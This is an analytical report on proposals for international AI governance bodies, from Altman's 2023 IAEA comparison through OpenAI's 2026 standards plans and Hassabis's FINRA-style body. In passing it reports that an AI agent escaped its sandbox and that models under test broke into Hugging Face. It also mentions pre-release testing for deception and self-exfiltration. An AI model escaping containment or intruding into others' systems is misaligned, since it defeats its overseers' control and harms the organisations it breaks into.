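Altman had raised the IAEA six days before the post, on 16 May, when he testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Another witness, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, brought up the idea of an international agency. Marcus said the agency would have to involve the whole world and companies would gain from it too, because they did not want to train a separate model for each of 190 countries. Senator Dick Durbin set aside the nuclear comparison because the US government had taken part in nuclear technology "from day one". He wanted to know how an international body could get authority over everyone who develops AI.

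According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman said that the United States should lead and "do things first", but that only a global approach would be effective. He admitted that this sounded naive and pointed to the IAEA as a precedent. He thought it could work because of the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive processors and U.S. power over the companies involved. In his view, the United States could set international standards that other countries would need to go along with.

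Altman was describing American control over something that other countries need, whereas the IAEA's mechanism rests on a bargain that states accepted. When Senator Lindsey Graham told him that no world organisation would get this right without dealing with China, Altman replied that "it doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as some set of standards or controls had global effect. So he had allowed for a US-led arrangement before OpenAI published the post.

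His most detailed answers were about an American agency. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman tells Senator John Kennedy that he would create an agency that licensed any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape "into the wild", and independent experts would audit the results. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, disagreed that a new agency was needed and wanted existing regulators to oversee particular uses of AI.

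Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for licensing should be, which the post leaves open. Altman said that the amount of compute would be the easiest measure, though the threshold would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to define the threshold by capability, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. If a compute threshold stays fixed while training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models will fall below it. A capability threshold avoids this problem, but inspectors can apply it only by testing a trained model, which thieves could already have stolen.

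Altman's written testimony was more cautious than his spoken answers. He asked policymakers to consider how to apply licensing "on a global scale" and to examine "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms", but did not name the IAEA. In his replies to senators' follow-up questions, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. He did not mention an international agency there, but the omission means little because the senators had mainly asked about American law. He conceded that nobody had settled how to define such models or how to spare smaller firms unnecessary regulation.

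### The world tour

Altman spent much of May and June 2023 travelling to meet governments, students and developers. In Abu Dhabi on 6 June, he again cited the IAEA as a case of the world agreeing to put guard rails on a very dangerous technology. Euronews' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023) quotes him as saying that AI is "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast". He hoped the United Arab Emirates could "play a real role" in bringing the world together.

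Four days later he told a conference in Beijing by video that the stakes for global cooperation had "never been higher" and that making advanced AI safe would need the best minds from around the world, including China's, according to Zheng's *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2023) paraphrased him as calling for countries to draw up international standards through an inclusive process, and for equal guardrails in every country. He was less accommodating in Europe, where he had said in late May that OpenAI might leave the EU if the bloc's planned AI law went too far.

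Altman had told senators that the United States should lead, Emiratis that he hoped for their help, and a Chinese audience that China should help shape the rules. These statements are compatible as long as the agency's membership and voting rules are left open. Diplomats negotiating a treaty would have to settle both, and they could not give every country the leading role. In February 2024, Altman told a summit in Dubai that the Emirates were well placed to lead the formation of a global AI watchdog, and he repeated his call for a body like the IAEA, according to The Circuit's *Sam Altman* (2024).

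### The response at the United Nations

Secretary-General Guterres took up the idea within three weeks. At a press briefing on 12 June 2023, he said that alarm over generative AI was loudest among its developers and that the world had to take their warnings seriously (Guterres, in *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). Asked about an agency, he said he would be "favourable to the idea" of one inspired by the IAEA (Creamer Media, 2023). News reports presented this as support for the companies. MalaysiaNow's *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) says he backed a proposal by "some artificial intelligence executives" and names OpenAI's in particular.

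But Guterres also said that "only member States can create" the agency, not the UN Secretariat. He was right about the law, so his support could do little to bring the agency about. Governments would have to negotiate a treaty, ratify it and pay for the inspectors. The Secretary-General can give speeches and appoint advisers, and Guterres already planned to have an advisory body at work by the end of the year.

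Guterres was less specific when he addressed the Security Council on 18 July 2023, at a meeting convened by Britain. The *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the meeting as the Council's first debate on AI. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity to support the governance of AI. He named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models. These bodies differ so much in their powers that a government could endorse his remarks without agreeing to inspections.

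He also told the Council that the private sector's leading role in AI "has few parallels in other strategic technologies", according to the United Nations. Durbin had made a similar point in the Senate. When governments founded the IAEA, they controlled most of the nuclear industry and could make commitments on its behalf. A state that signed an AI treaty would first have to pass laws binding its own companies.

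Specialists in nuclear policy were sceptical. In June 2023 Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the IAEA might not be the best model for regulating AI. Later that month Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, wrote that the nuclear model would not work for AI. The dispute depends largely on whether AI development involves anything that inspectors could count and track as they do uranium.

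Guterres launched his advisory body on 26 October 2023 (United Nations, *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). A year later, the body declined to recommend an agency like the one OpenAI had described.

OpenAI's position changed too, at least in Washington. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. OpenAI came back to the idea of an international body in 2026, but by then it wanted the United States to lead it.

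## OpenAI's 2026 proposals for a US-led international body

OpenAI's Sam Altman was already calling for a US-led coalition on AI in July 2024. He wrote in the Washington Post that control of AI was the "urgent question of our time" and that the coalition should ensure "democratic AI" prevailed over "authoritarian AI", according to *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024). During 2026, the company repeatedly changed its account of what the United States should lead. It first proposed something like the IAEA, but by September it was proposing a process for writing voluntary technical standards.

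### From New Delhi to Washington

Altman's first statement of the year was close to his position in 2023. On 19 February he told a summit in New Delhi that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He did not repeat OpenAI's 2023 list of inspections, audits and limits on deployment, but he added a requirement that the body be able to respond rapidly when circumstances change. OpenAI believed that early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them.

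The IAEA is an odd model for a body that needs to act quickly. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the agency's members took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol, and dozens of states still have not brought one into force. Governments could let an AI agency's staff update technical thresholds without a new agreement, but this would give the staff more authority than the IAEA's members have ever given theirs. Altman did not say whether he wanted an AI agency to have that authority.

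In the same speech he warned that centralising AI in "one company or country could lead to ruin". Three months later, his company proposed a global AI body led by the United States. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, raised the idea with reporters in Washington on 13 May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane wanted the United States to use its lead in AI to build the body, with China as a possible member. He said it could resemble the IAEA and could be set up by linking CAISI with other countries' AI safety institutes.

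Lehane named a starting point, which OpenAI's 2023 post lacked. The institutes already exist, so governments could link them without negotiating a treaty. But linking them would not give them new powers. CAISI's tests are voluntary, and a network of such institutes would also depend on voluntary cooperation. OpenAI wanted to change this within the United States, where it asked for a legal requirement that government researchers evaluate the most advanced models.

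The comparison with the IAEA was also imprecise. Claims Journal's summary says the IAEA "sets global safety standards" to prevent the spread of weapons, which conflates the agency's safety standards, which are mostly advisory, with its safeguards, which are binding. Linked safety institutes would resemble only the advisory side. The United States also does not lead the IAEA. It has one vote on the Board, like every other member.

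It was also unclear whether the US government wanted to lead the body. White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject global governance of AI, and China's membership made it harder to persuade them to accept the plan.

### The G7 summit in Evian

By June, OpenAI was treating the international body as a more distant prospect. In its policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) supported a leading role for the US government in "setting common international standards". It mentioned "international governance bodies" to "facilitate coordination" on risks, safeguards and security incidents, but only as one of several more ambitious ideas that policymakers should begin to consider. It wanted much firmer rules within the United States, and asked Congress to make CAISI evaluate the most capable models and monitor progress towards recursive self-improvement. It also wanted the federal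 rules to override state laws on the same risks.

OpenAI kept to this split between binding rules in the US and coordination abroad for the rest of the year. There is a reasonable case for it, since Congress can bind American companies by statute, while an international body can't bind anyone until governments give it the power. The drawback is that foreign governments would have to rely for their safety on American law, which they have no vote on.

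Two weeks later Altman took the idea to the leaders of the G7 countries (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy). They had invited the heads of the main AI companies to a working lunch on 17 June, during their summit at Evian in France. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), Altman spoke first among the executives and suggested an international forum, potentially under US leadership, that would set standards for advanced models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a US-led standards body at the same summit.

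Lehane said afterwards that the countries and companies in the room had been "coalescing" around a forum for "the different democratic countries". That description left out China, which had been a possible member in May. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 countries set up that board after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks to the world's financial system. Its members agree on policies and review one another's progress, but its decisions are not legally binding, so a similar forum would be much weaker than the IAEA.

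A week before the talks, the Trump administration had shut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, on security grounds. Lehane said he hoped the standards would be "an avenue or pathway" to continued access to frontier models. Altman also told the leaders that OpenAI was "an American company" under US law, but that it recognised "the sovereignty of the democratic nations in this room", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Those two commitments would conflict if Washington ordered the company to cut off one of those nations.

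### Altman's forum

Altman proposed "a US-led international forum" in the Financial Times on 1 July. It would establish accepted standards, provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (Wright, *America First*, 2026). Altman wanted government representatives and independent technical experts to take part. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he thought the forum could also govern the AI laboratories and guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing".

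Altman (2026) proposes, in the Arabic translation of his article, *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, that countries earn membership by following the forum's rules. Companies in those countries would undergo periodic audits and certification, and in return they would get reliable access to advanced systems. He suggests the countries at the G7 summit as the founding group. He also warns that without global safety standards, the only option would be strict limits on AI, which each country might impose on its own.

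Periodic audits and certification were new in 2026, and they are real checks, but it is less clear whom they would apply to. Altman offered access to frontier models as the reward for passing an audit. That matters to a Canadian bank or a Japanese carmaker that wants to use the models, but not to OpenAI, which already has them. Altman said the forum could govern the laboratories, but he did not say that a laboratory would have to pass an audit before it trained or released a model.

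Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent, along with aviation safety and the rules of global finance, and pointed out that governments had founded it early in the Cold War. The IAEA is a fair counterexample to the view that rivals can never cooperate on a dangerous technology. But the Soviet Union and the United States joined an agency that neither of them led, whereas the United States would lead Altman's forum. His forum looks more like Eisenhower's fuel bank, which few countries used because they could buy fuel from suppliers directly.

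### What access could buy

Many governments would probably give something in return for secure access to American models. According to Wright, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic in June to block its Fable 5 model for all "foreign persons", at such short notice that the company had to withdraw it from the market entirely for about two weeks. A country whose banks and hospitals depend on American models has good reason to want a guarantee that this will not happen again.

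AI companies also have a means of enforcement that nuclear suppliers lack. The most advanced American models mostly run on their developers' own servers, so a developer can cut off a customer within minutes, while a state that breaks its safeguards agreement can keep its reactor.

OpenAI cannot promise this access, because the US government can forbid it. When Altman's article appeared, OpenAI had agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to partners that the government had approved, though it said this should not become "the long-term default". The forum could guarantee access only if the government gave up a power it had used the month before. Altman did not openly ask for that. Wright suggests that Altman may have stressed US leadership partly to make global cooperation palatable to a president who campaigned on "America First".

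The threat of exclusion is also less effective if countries can get good models elsewhere. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) expected models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, to become widely available and nearly as capable as the best models of that time. American developers complain that Chinese companies use the outputs of American models to build competing systems at a fraction of the cost. A country outside the forum might therefore be a few months or a year behind, which many governments could accept.

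Access works best on countries that have no frontier developer, which are also the least likely to build a dangerous model. The NPT has a similar imbalance, but its purpose was to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Altman said he wanted to prevent an unsafe race among laboratories, and those laboratories are already at the frontier.

The US government, which would lead the forum, might also have a financial interest in AI companies. Wright cites a Financial Times report that Altman was in early talks about giving the Trump administration 5% of OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's latest valuation, if its competitors made similar arrangements. If the government owned shares in the leading developers, other members would have reason to doubt that its analysis of those developers' models was impartial, even if it ran the forum honestly.

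### The Brookings condition

On the day Altman's article appeared, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a response to what the companies had said in Evian. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) treats the offer as self-serving but useful. It calls the companies' wish to avoid different rules in every country a legitimate concern, and says governments could use the same process to get something in return.

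Brookings said that governments and civil society must help the companies write the standards, and that the standards must be enforceable, because with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Industry standards usually deal with technical matters, such as how AI agents communicate with one another. Brookings also wanted rules on how companies behave in the market, covering whether the large developers give smaller firms access to models and computing power, with audits to check their conduct.

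For evidence that enforcement is possible without a treaty, Brookings pointed to finance. The Financial Action Task Force blacklists countries that do too little against money laundering, and banks elsewhere then treat them with suspicion. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. (Brookings says the G7 created the Basel Committee after the 2008 crisis. Central bankers actually founded it in 1974, and the crisis led to its third set of rules.)

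These examples fit Altman's forum quite well. Access to American models could give countries a reason to comply, as access to the banking system does for the task force, and national regulators could enforce common AI standards as they enforce the Basel rules. But bank regulators can demand a bank's books and punish it if the figures are false, and in July 2026 no American regulator had comparable powers over a frontier developer. Governments would have to create those powers before an international standard could be enforced.

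Brookings' wider agenda might make its own condition harder to meet. Governments that agree a model escaping its test environment is dangerous may still disagree about competition policy, and American companies would resist rules on sharing their computing power. A narrow standard, like the narrow agency OpenAI wanted in 2023, would be easier to agree on.

### The September proposal

OpenAI did not take up the demand for international enforcement, and during the summer it concentrated on American law. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, it said it expected states to pass similar laws that would add up to a national standard. The United States would then build a global approach on that standard.

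Lehane went further on 9 September, calling for mandatory national rules for the few frontier laboratories. He also wanted countries to adopt compatible ways of measuring capabilities, managing risk and "determining when and how development should slow or stop". OpenAI had not mentioned stopping in its earlier 2026 proposals for an international body. A few days later OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body modelled on the organisation that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Lehane had written that any such standards would complement federal law, not replace it.

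OpenAI then published its international plan on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, two days before Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Constantin (2026) describes the plan in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. It would start with the network of AI safety institutes in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. CAISI and national industry bodies would run the standard-setting process, consulting developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics. The standards would focus on frontier models, as measured by capability benchmarks, and on AI systems that do AI research.

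Each government would then decide whether to adopt the standards and how to fit them into its own law. OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". The plan therefore dropped the licensing that Altman had supported in the Senate in 2023 and the power to restrict deployment that OpenAI had wanted an international authority to have.

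OpenAI suggested three areas for standards. The first is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company. Developers need a shared definition because one company might count the share of its code that AI writes, while another counts the share of experiments that AI designs and runs without a person's approval. The same company could score 90% on one measure and 10% on the other.

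The second area is human oversight, where the standards would specify, among other things, which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person. A plausible example is an AI agent changing how its successor is trained or monitored. OpenAI worried that careless self-improvement could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understand.

The third area is incidents, which companies would track, report and classify on a common scale of severity. In *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks*, Curi (2026) reports that an OpenAI official said the standards should cover incidents during testing as well as after release. This would include the Hugging Face break-in, since the models responsible were still being tested. If a reporting standard had existed then, OpenAI would have known what to report and how to grade it, but it would have had no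 duty to report unless American law had adopted the standard. Lehane wanted the law to require reporting, along with prompt written notice to any organisation whose systems a model breaks into.

OpenAI proposed common units of measurement and reporting forms, but no inspectors like the IAEA's. These would still be useful, because inspectors need agreed units before they can check anything. But the companies themselves would supply the figures on automated research, and the plan gives no outsider the right to check them. A standard could define the point at which development should stop, as Lehane wanted, but nobody could order a company to stop there unless a government had made that limit law.

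Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the ten institutes, described its role in similar terms in October. It wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", but to contribute to best practice that could later inform formal standards (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

OpenAI's plan is weaker than the precedents it cites. OpenAI pointed to aviation and financial stability as fields where countries share technical standards and keep their national authority. But aviation's shared standards rest on a treaty, and national authorities certify aircraft, which is the kind of approval requirement OpenAI ruled out for AI.

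### Why China might refuse

OpenAI argued that the United States was "well positioned to lead because its AI industry is at the technical frontier". It added that leading now would decide whether the country "shapes the global AI framework" or watches a fragmented one develop, according to eNCA's *OpenAI calls for US to lead global effort on AI standards* (2026). This argument is aimed at American readers, and a Chinese official could take it as a reason not to join. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), a news report on the proposal, asked whether Beijing would trust the United States to define global standards.

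China has several reasons not to join the forum. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls that keep advanced chips out of China and issued the June order against foreign users of Anthropic's models. OpenAI wrote that the standards should not favour particular countries, but China is not among the ten countries whose institutes would take part. China also has its own World AI Cooperation Organization, where it does not have to accept another country's leadership. The forum's main reward, access to the best American models, is worth little to China because the US government is unlikely to grant it that access on any terms.

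An American-led group could start without China. Most of the computing power in the largest AI clusters is in the United States, so common standards for American laboratories alone would cover most frontier development. The IAEA also began without the People's Republic of China, which joined in 1984. Starting without China works for measuring progress and reporting incidents, where an American company gives up little by going first. It works less well for a decision to slow or stop development, because American companies and their government would worry that Chinese developers would use the time to catch up.

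The US and China may not need a common leader to cooperate on AI incidents. Curi reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) mentions a possible hotline. Both sides would need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report, and OpenAI's severity scale could help with that even if China never accepted the rest of the plan.

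### The November post on capability limits

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which returned to limits on AI itself. They wrote that their belief in human control was a reason both to keep building AI and "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before they pass each successive capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow.

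In 2023, OpenAI suggested a yearly cap on AI progress without saying how to measure that progress. In the post, Altman and Brockman also proposed a measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text and which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it a week earlier, when he called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*), and had published the company's own scores.

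To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text piece by piece and records the probability p that the model assigned to each piece that actually came next. For a text of N pieces:

Perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of the inverses is 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and its cube root is 4. A score of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

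Perplexity takes little computation to calculate, and it gives one number that usually improves as developers train larger models on more data. But it has weaknesses as the basis for an agreement. The score depends on the test text and on how a model divides words into pieces, so developers would have to agree on both. It may not reflect abilities that come from later training, tools or more time to reason. A company could also stay under a limit by deliberately making its model slightly worse at predicting text. And the limits are supposed to be about how a model compares with a person, which perplexity does not itself measure.

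Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that they did not say where it should be, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would happen to a laboratory that did not. Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, called the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since they also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. OpenAI had also paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its sandbox, and said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

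The post does not say to whom a developer would have to demonstrate its safeguards. If it is a government or an international body that can refuse approval, the thresholds amount to the approval requirements that OpenAI had ruled out for its international standards in September. If each company judges its own safeguards, the rule adds little to OpenAI's stated practice of slowing or stopping development when its own framework requires it.

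## Google DeepMind's proposals, from international institutions to an industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body to judge developers' safeguards. The industry would pay for it and the US government would oversee it. The company's earlier ideas were more international. Some of its researchers outlined a set of global institutions in 2023, and in 2025 Hassabis still spoke of bodies like the IAEA and the UN.

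### The 2023 paper on international institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) came out two months after OpenAI's post on superintelligence. It sets out what international bodies could do about AI and which existing organisations they might copy. It is a research paper, not company policy. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, and most of the others were academics. The paper describes four possible institutions without recommending that governments create all of them, or any one in particular.

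A Commission on Frontier AI would give governments an agreed scientific account of the technology's opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The researchers doubted that there was enough science to summarise, because research on the risks of advanced AI was thin compared with the 14,000 papers used in the climate panel's most recent assessment. They also worried that governments would politicise the work, and that a more representative commission might find it harder to agree on anything useful. The UN has since created a similar body, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the paper.

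The Advanced AI Governance Organization comes closest to what OpenAI had asked for. It would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its models are the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Financial Action Task Force and the IAEA. The first two mainly review countries' rules, whereas an organisation that copied IAEA safeguards would also look for large data centres and inspect them. Ho and colleagues mentioned such inspections only as an idea other observers had raised, and expected governments to find more intrusive monitoring harder to agree on.

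"International Institutions for Advanced AI" suggests two reasons a country might join. Members could get access to advanced AI or computing power, and they could refuse to import AI from countries that the organisation had not certified, much as states keep out airlines from countries that fail aviation standards. A small group of like-minded countries could reach decisions faster but might struggle to enlist others later. OpenAI's plan for a forum that starts with the G7 has the same weakness.

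Another difficulty was that international standards take years to write, while AI changes within months. The paper cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. This is why Altman told senators that a compute threshold would have to keep changing.

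The third institution, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or build advanced AI and distribute it to countries that lack it. It is modelled partly on Gavi, a partnership of governments and companies that supplies vaccines to poor countries, and on the IAEA's fuel bank. The Collaborative could also offer countries access in exchange for accepting restrictions, as Altman proposed three years later. But many countries would need better infrastructure and training to make much use of the technology, and the Collaborative might spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. That risk is easier for nuclear suppliers to manage, because reactor fuel needs further enrichment before anyone can make a bomb from it. An AI model that helps one laboratory design medicines might, without modification, help another design a toxin.

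The AI Safety Project would gather leading researchers, with plenty of compute, to work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. The paper compares it with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in France. Its researchers would need access to the companies' best models, which the companies might refuse for fear that someone would copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The project might also draw safety experts away from the laboratories doing the risky work.

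### Hassabis's three precedents in 2025

Hassabis took up several of these ideas during 2025. He wanted an international research project like CERN, a monitor like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects, and above them a body like the UN in which many countries would have a say. This was the most international arrangement that the head of a leading AI company had suggested. Unlike OpenAI's 2023 post, it had a clear place for something like the UN.

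He described it only in outline, and its parts would be hard to combine. CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Physicists can accept those terms because the discovery of a new particle has no military use. A project that built the most advanced AI could hardly publish its models, and members would argue over who could use them. The monitor would also have to keep secrets, as IAEA inspectors do, while the body above it answered to dozens of governments that wanted to know what the monitor had found.

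At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis said that rules to control AI work only when most nations agree to them, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He added that this "seems to be very difficult for the world to do" and pointed to the record on climate change. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement.

In January 2026 he still stressed international cooperation on safety standards, according to *The Day After AGI*, Digital Watch's summary of his Davos session with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At the time he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade. Six months later he proposed starting with one country, which anyone has a reason to do if they expect AGI that soon and doubt that most countries will agree in time.

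### The essay of July 2026

Hassabis published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. He wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and that companies and countries were racing ahead with the technology faster than anyone could understand it. He thought researchers could solve the technical problems if they had enough time, but that they weren't getting it because of the race.

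Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI, either as a public-private partnership or as a self-regulatory body under federal supervision. The AI industry would provide most of the money, and the body would need a lot of it to compete with the laboratories for staff and pay for large-scale testing. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), though the essay does not specify this.

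The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whether open or closed and regardless of its country of origin, and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Frontier Labs would be expected, for example, to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research. Models below the thresholds, for example from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

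At first, developers would voluntarily share each new model for review "up to 30 days before release". The standards body would test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help where national security was involved. The body would revise the tests, perhaps every quarter. Eventually it would write its own tests and keep them secret from developers, who could otherwise train a model to pass without making it safer.

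Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", the government could make it compulsory, and a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This would in effect be a licensing requirement, much stronger than the international standards OpenAI proposed two months later, which ruled out approval requirements. The essay does not set a date for the change or say who would decide that the tests were good enough.

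Hassabis also wrote that the system could be "ratcheted up" if the situation became serious enough, to the point of "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". He did not say what would trigger a slowdown, how the board would vote on one or what would happen to a laboratory that did not slow down. Competitors who agree to slow down may also risk breaking antitrust law.

Hassabis proposed that companies submit models for testing at most 30 days before release. A company that handed over a model two days before launch would meet his terms, and testers could do little in that time. Some reports describe a stricter requirement, including *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), which puts submission "at least 30 days" before release.

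A larger gap is that the reviews would come just before release, after a company has trained the model and possibly used it internally for months. One week after the essay appeared, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into Hugging Face. A review just before release might have come too late to prevent that. It would also do little about recursive self-improvement, which can happen entirely inside a company.

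The moving threshold creates another problem. If the body keeps raising it to keep pace with the best models, a model that counted as frontier one year could be exempt the next, even though it would be just as good at finding flaws in a hospital's software. Fixed thresholds for particular dangerous abilities would avoid this, but would cover more and more developers as training gets cheaper.

### From an American body to an international one

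The international part of the essay is short. Hassabis called the American body "a strong starting point" for shared international standards. He hoped it would lead other countries to a consensus on the most serious risks while giving everyone access to the benefits. He no longer mentioned CERN, the IAEA or the UN.

The plan could still have effects abroad, because a Chinese or French company that wanted American customers would have to pass the same tests once they became compulsory. Kahn compares this with medicines, where many national regulators rely on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration. He also notes that the method would not reach a government that builds a powerful model for its own army, since it has no need to sell the model in the United States.

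Open models are hard to control this way too. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people anywhere can copy them, and a ban on deployment in the United States would mostly affect companies that obey American law. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be present in open models that no government controls. If he is right, a body that can only keep models off the American market would have little control over some of the models he worries about.

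Foreign governments also have reason to be wary of a U.S. standards body funded by American industry. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by three policy specialists and published by the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would hesitate to accept such a body as the judge of international standards. The IAEA, by contrast, gets its money from its member states.

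### How FINRA works

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body of American stockbrokers, which is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses people who work in securities and resolves disputes.

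FINRA's authority comes from federal law. A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to join, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members. An expelled firm loses most of its business, so members have good reason to obey.

The securities industry funds FINRA and provides much of its expertise, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules. It also inspects the organisation and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Members of the public must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

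Even so, FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one now and then than to follow the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages as "restricted", it applied the label to none of them. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on lawsuits over securities, thought at least 13 deserved the label.

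AI would be harder to police than stockbroking. FINRA's examiners can compare a firm's trades with its records, and they have decades of cases to learn from. Specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations argue that there is not yet a settled science of testing frontier models. Models become too capable for existing benchmarks, testers often do not report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the system. An AI body would also hold or have access to unreleased models from every leading laboratory, which would make it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

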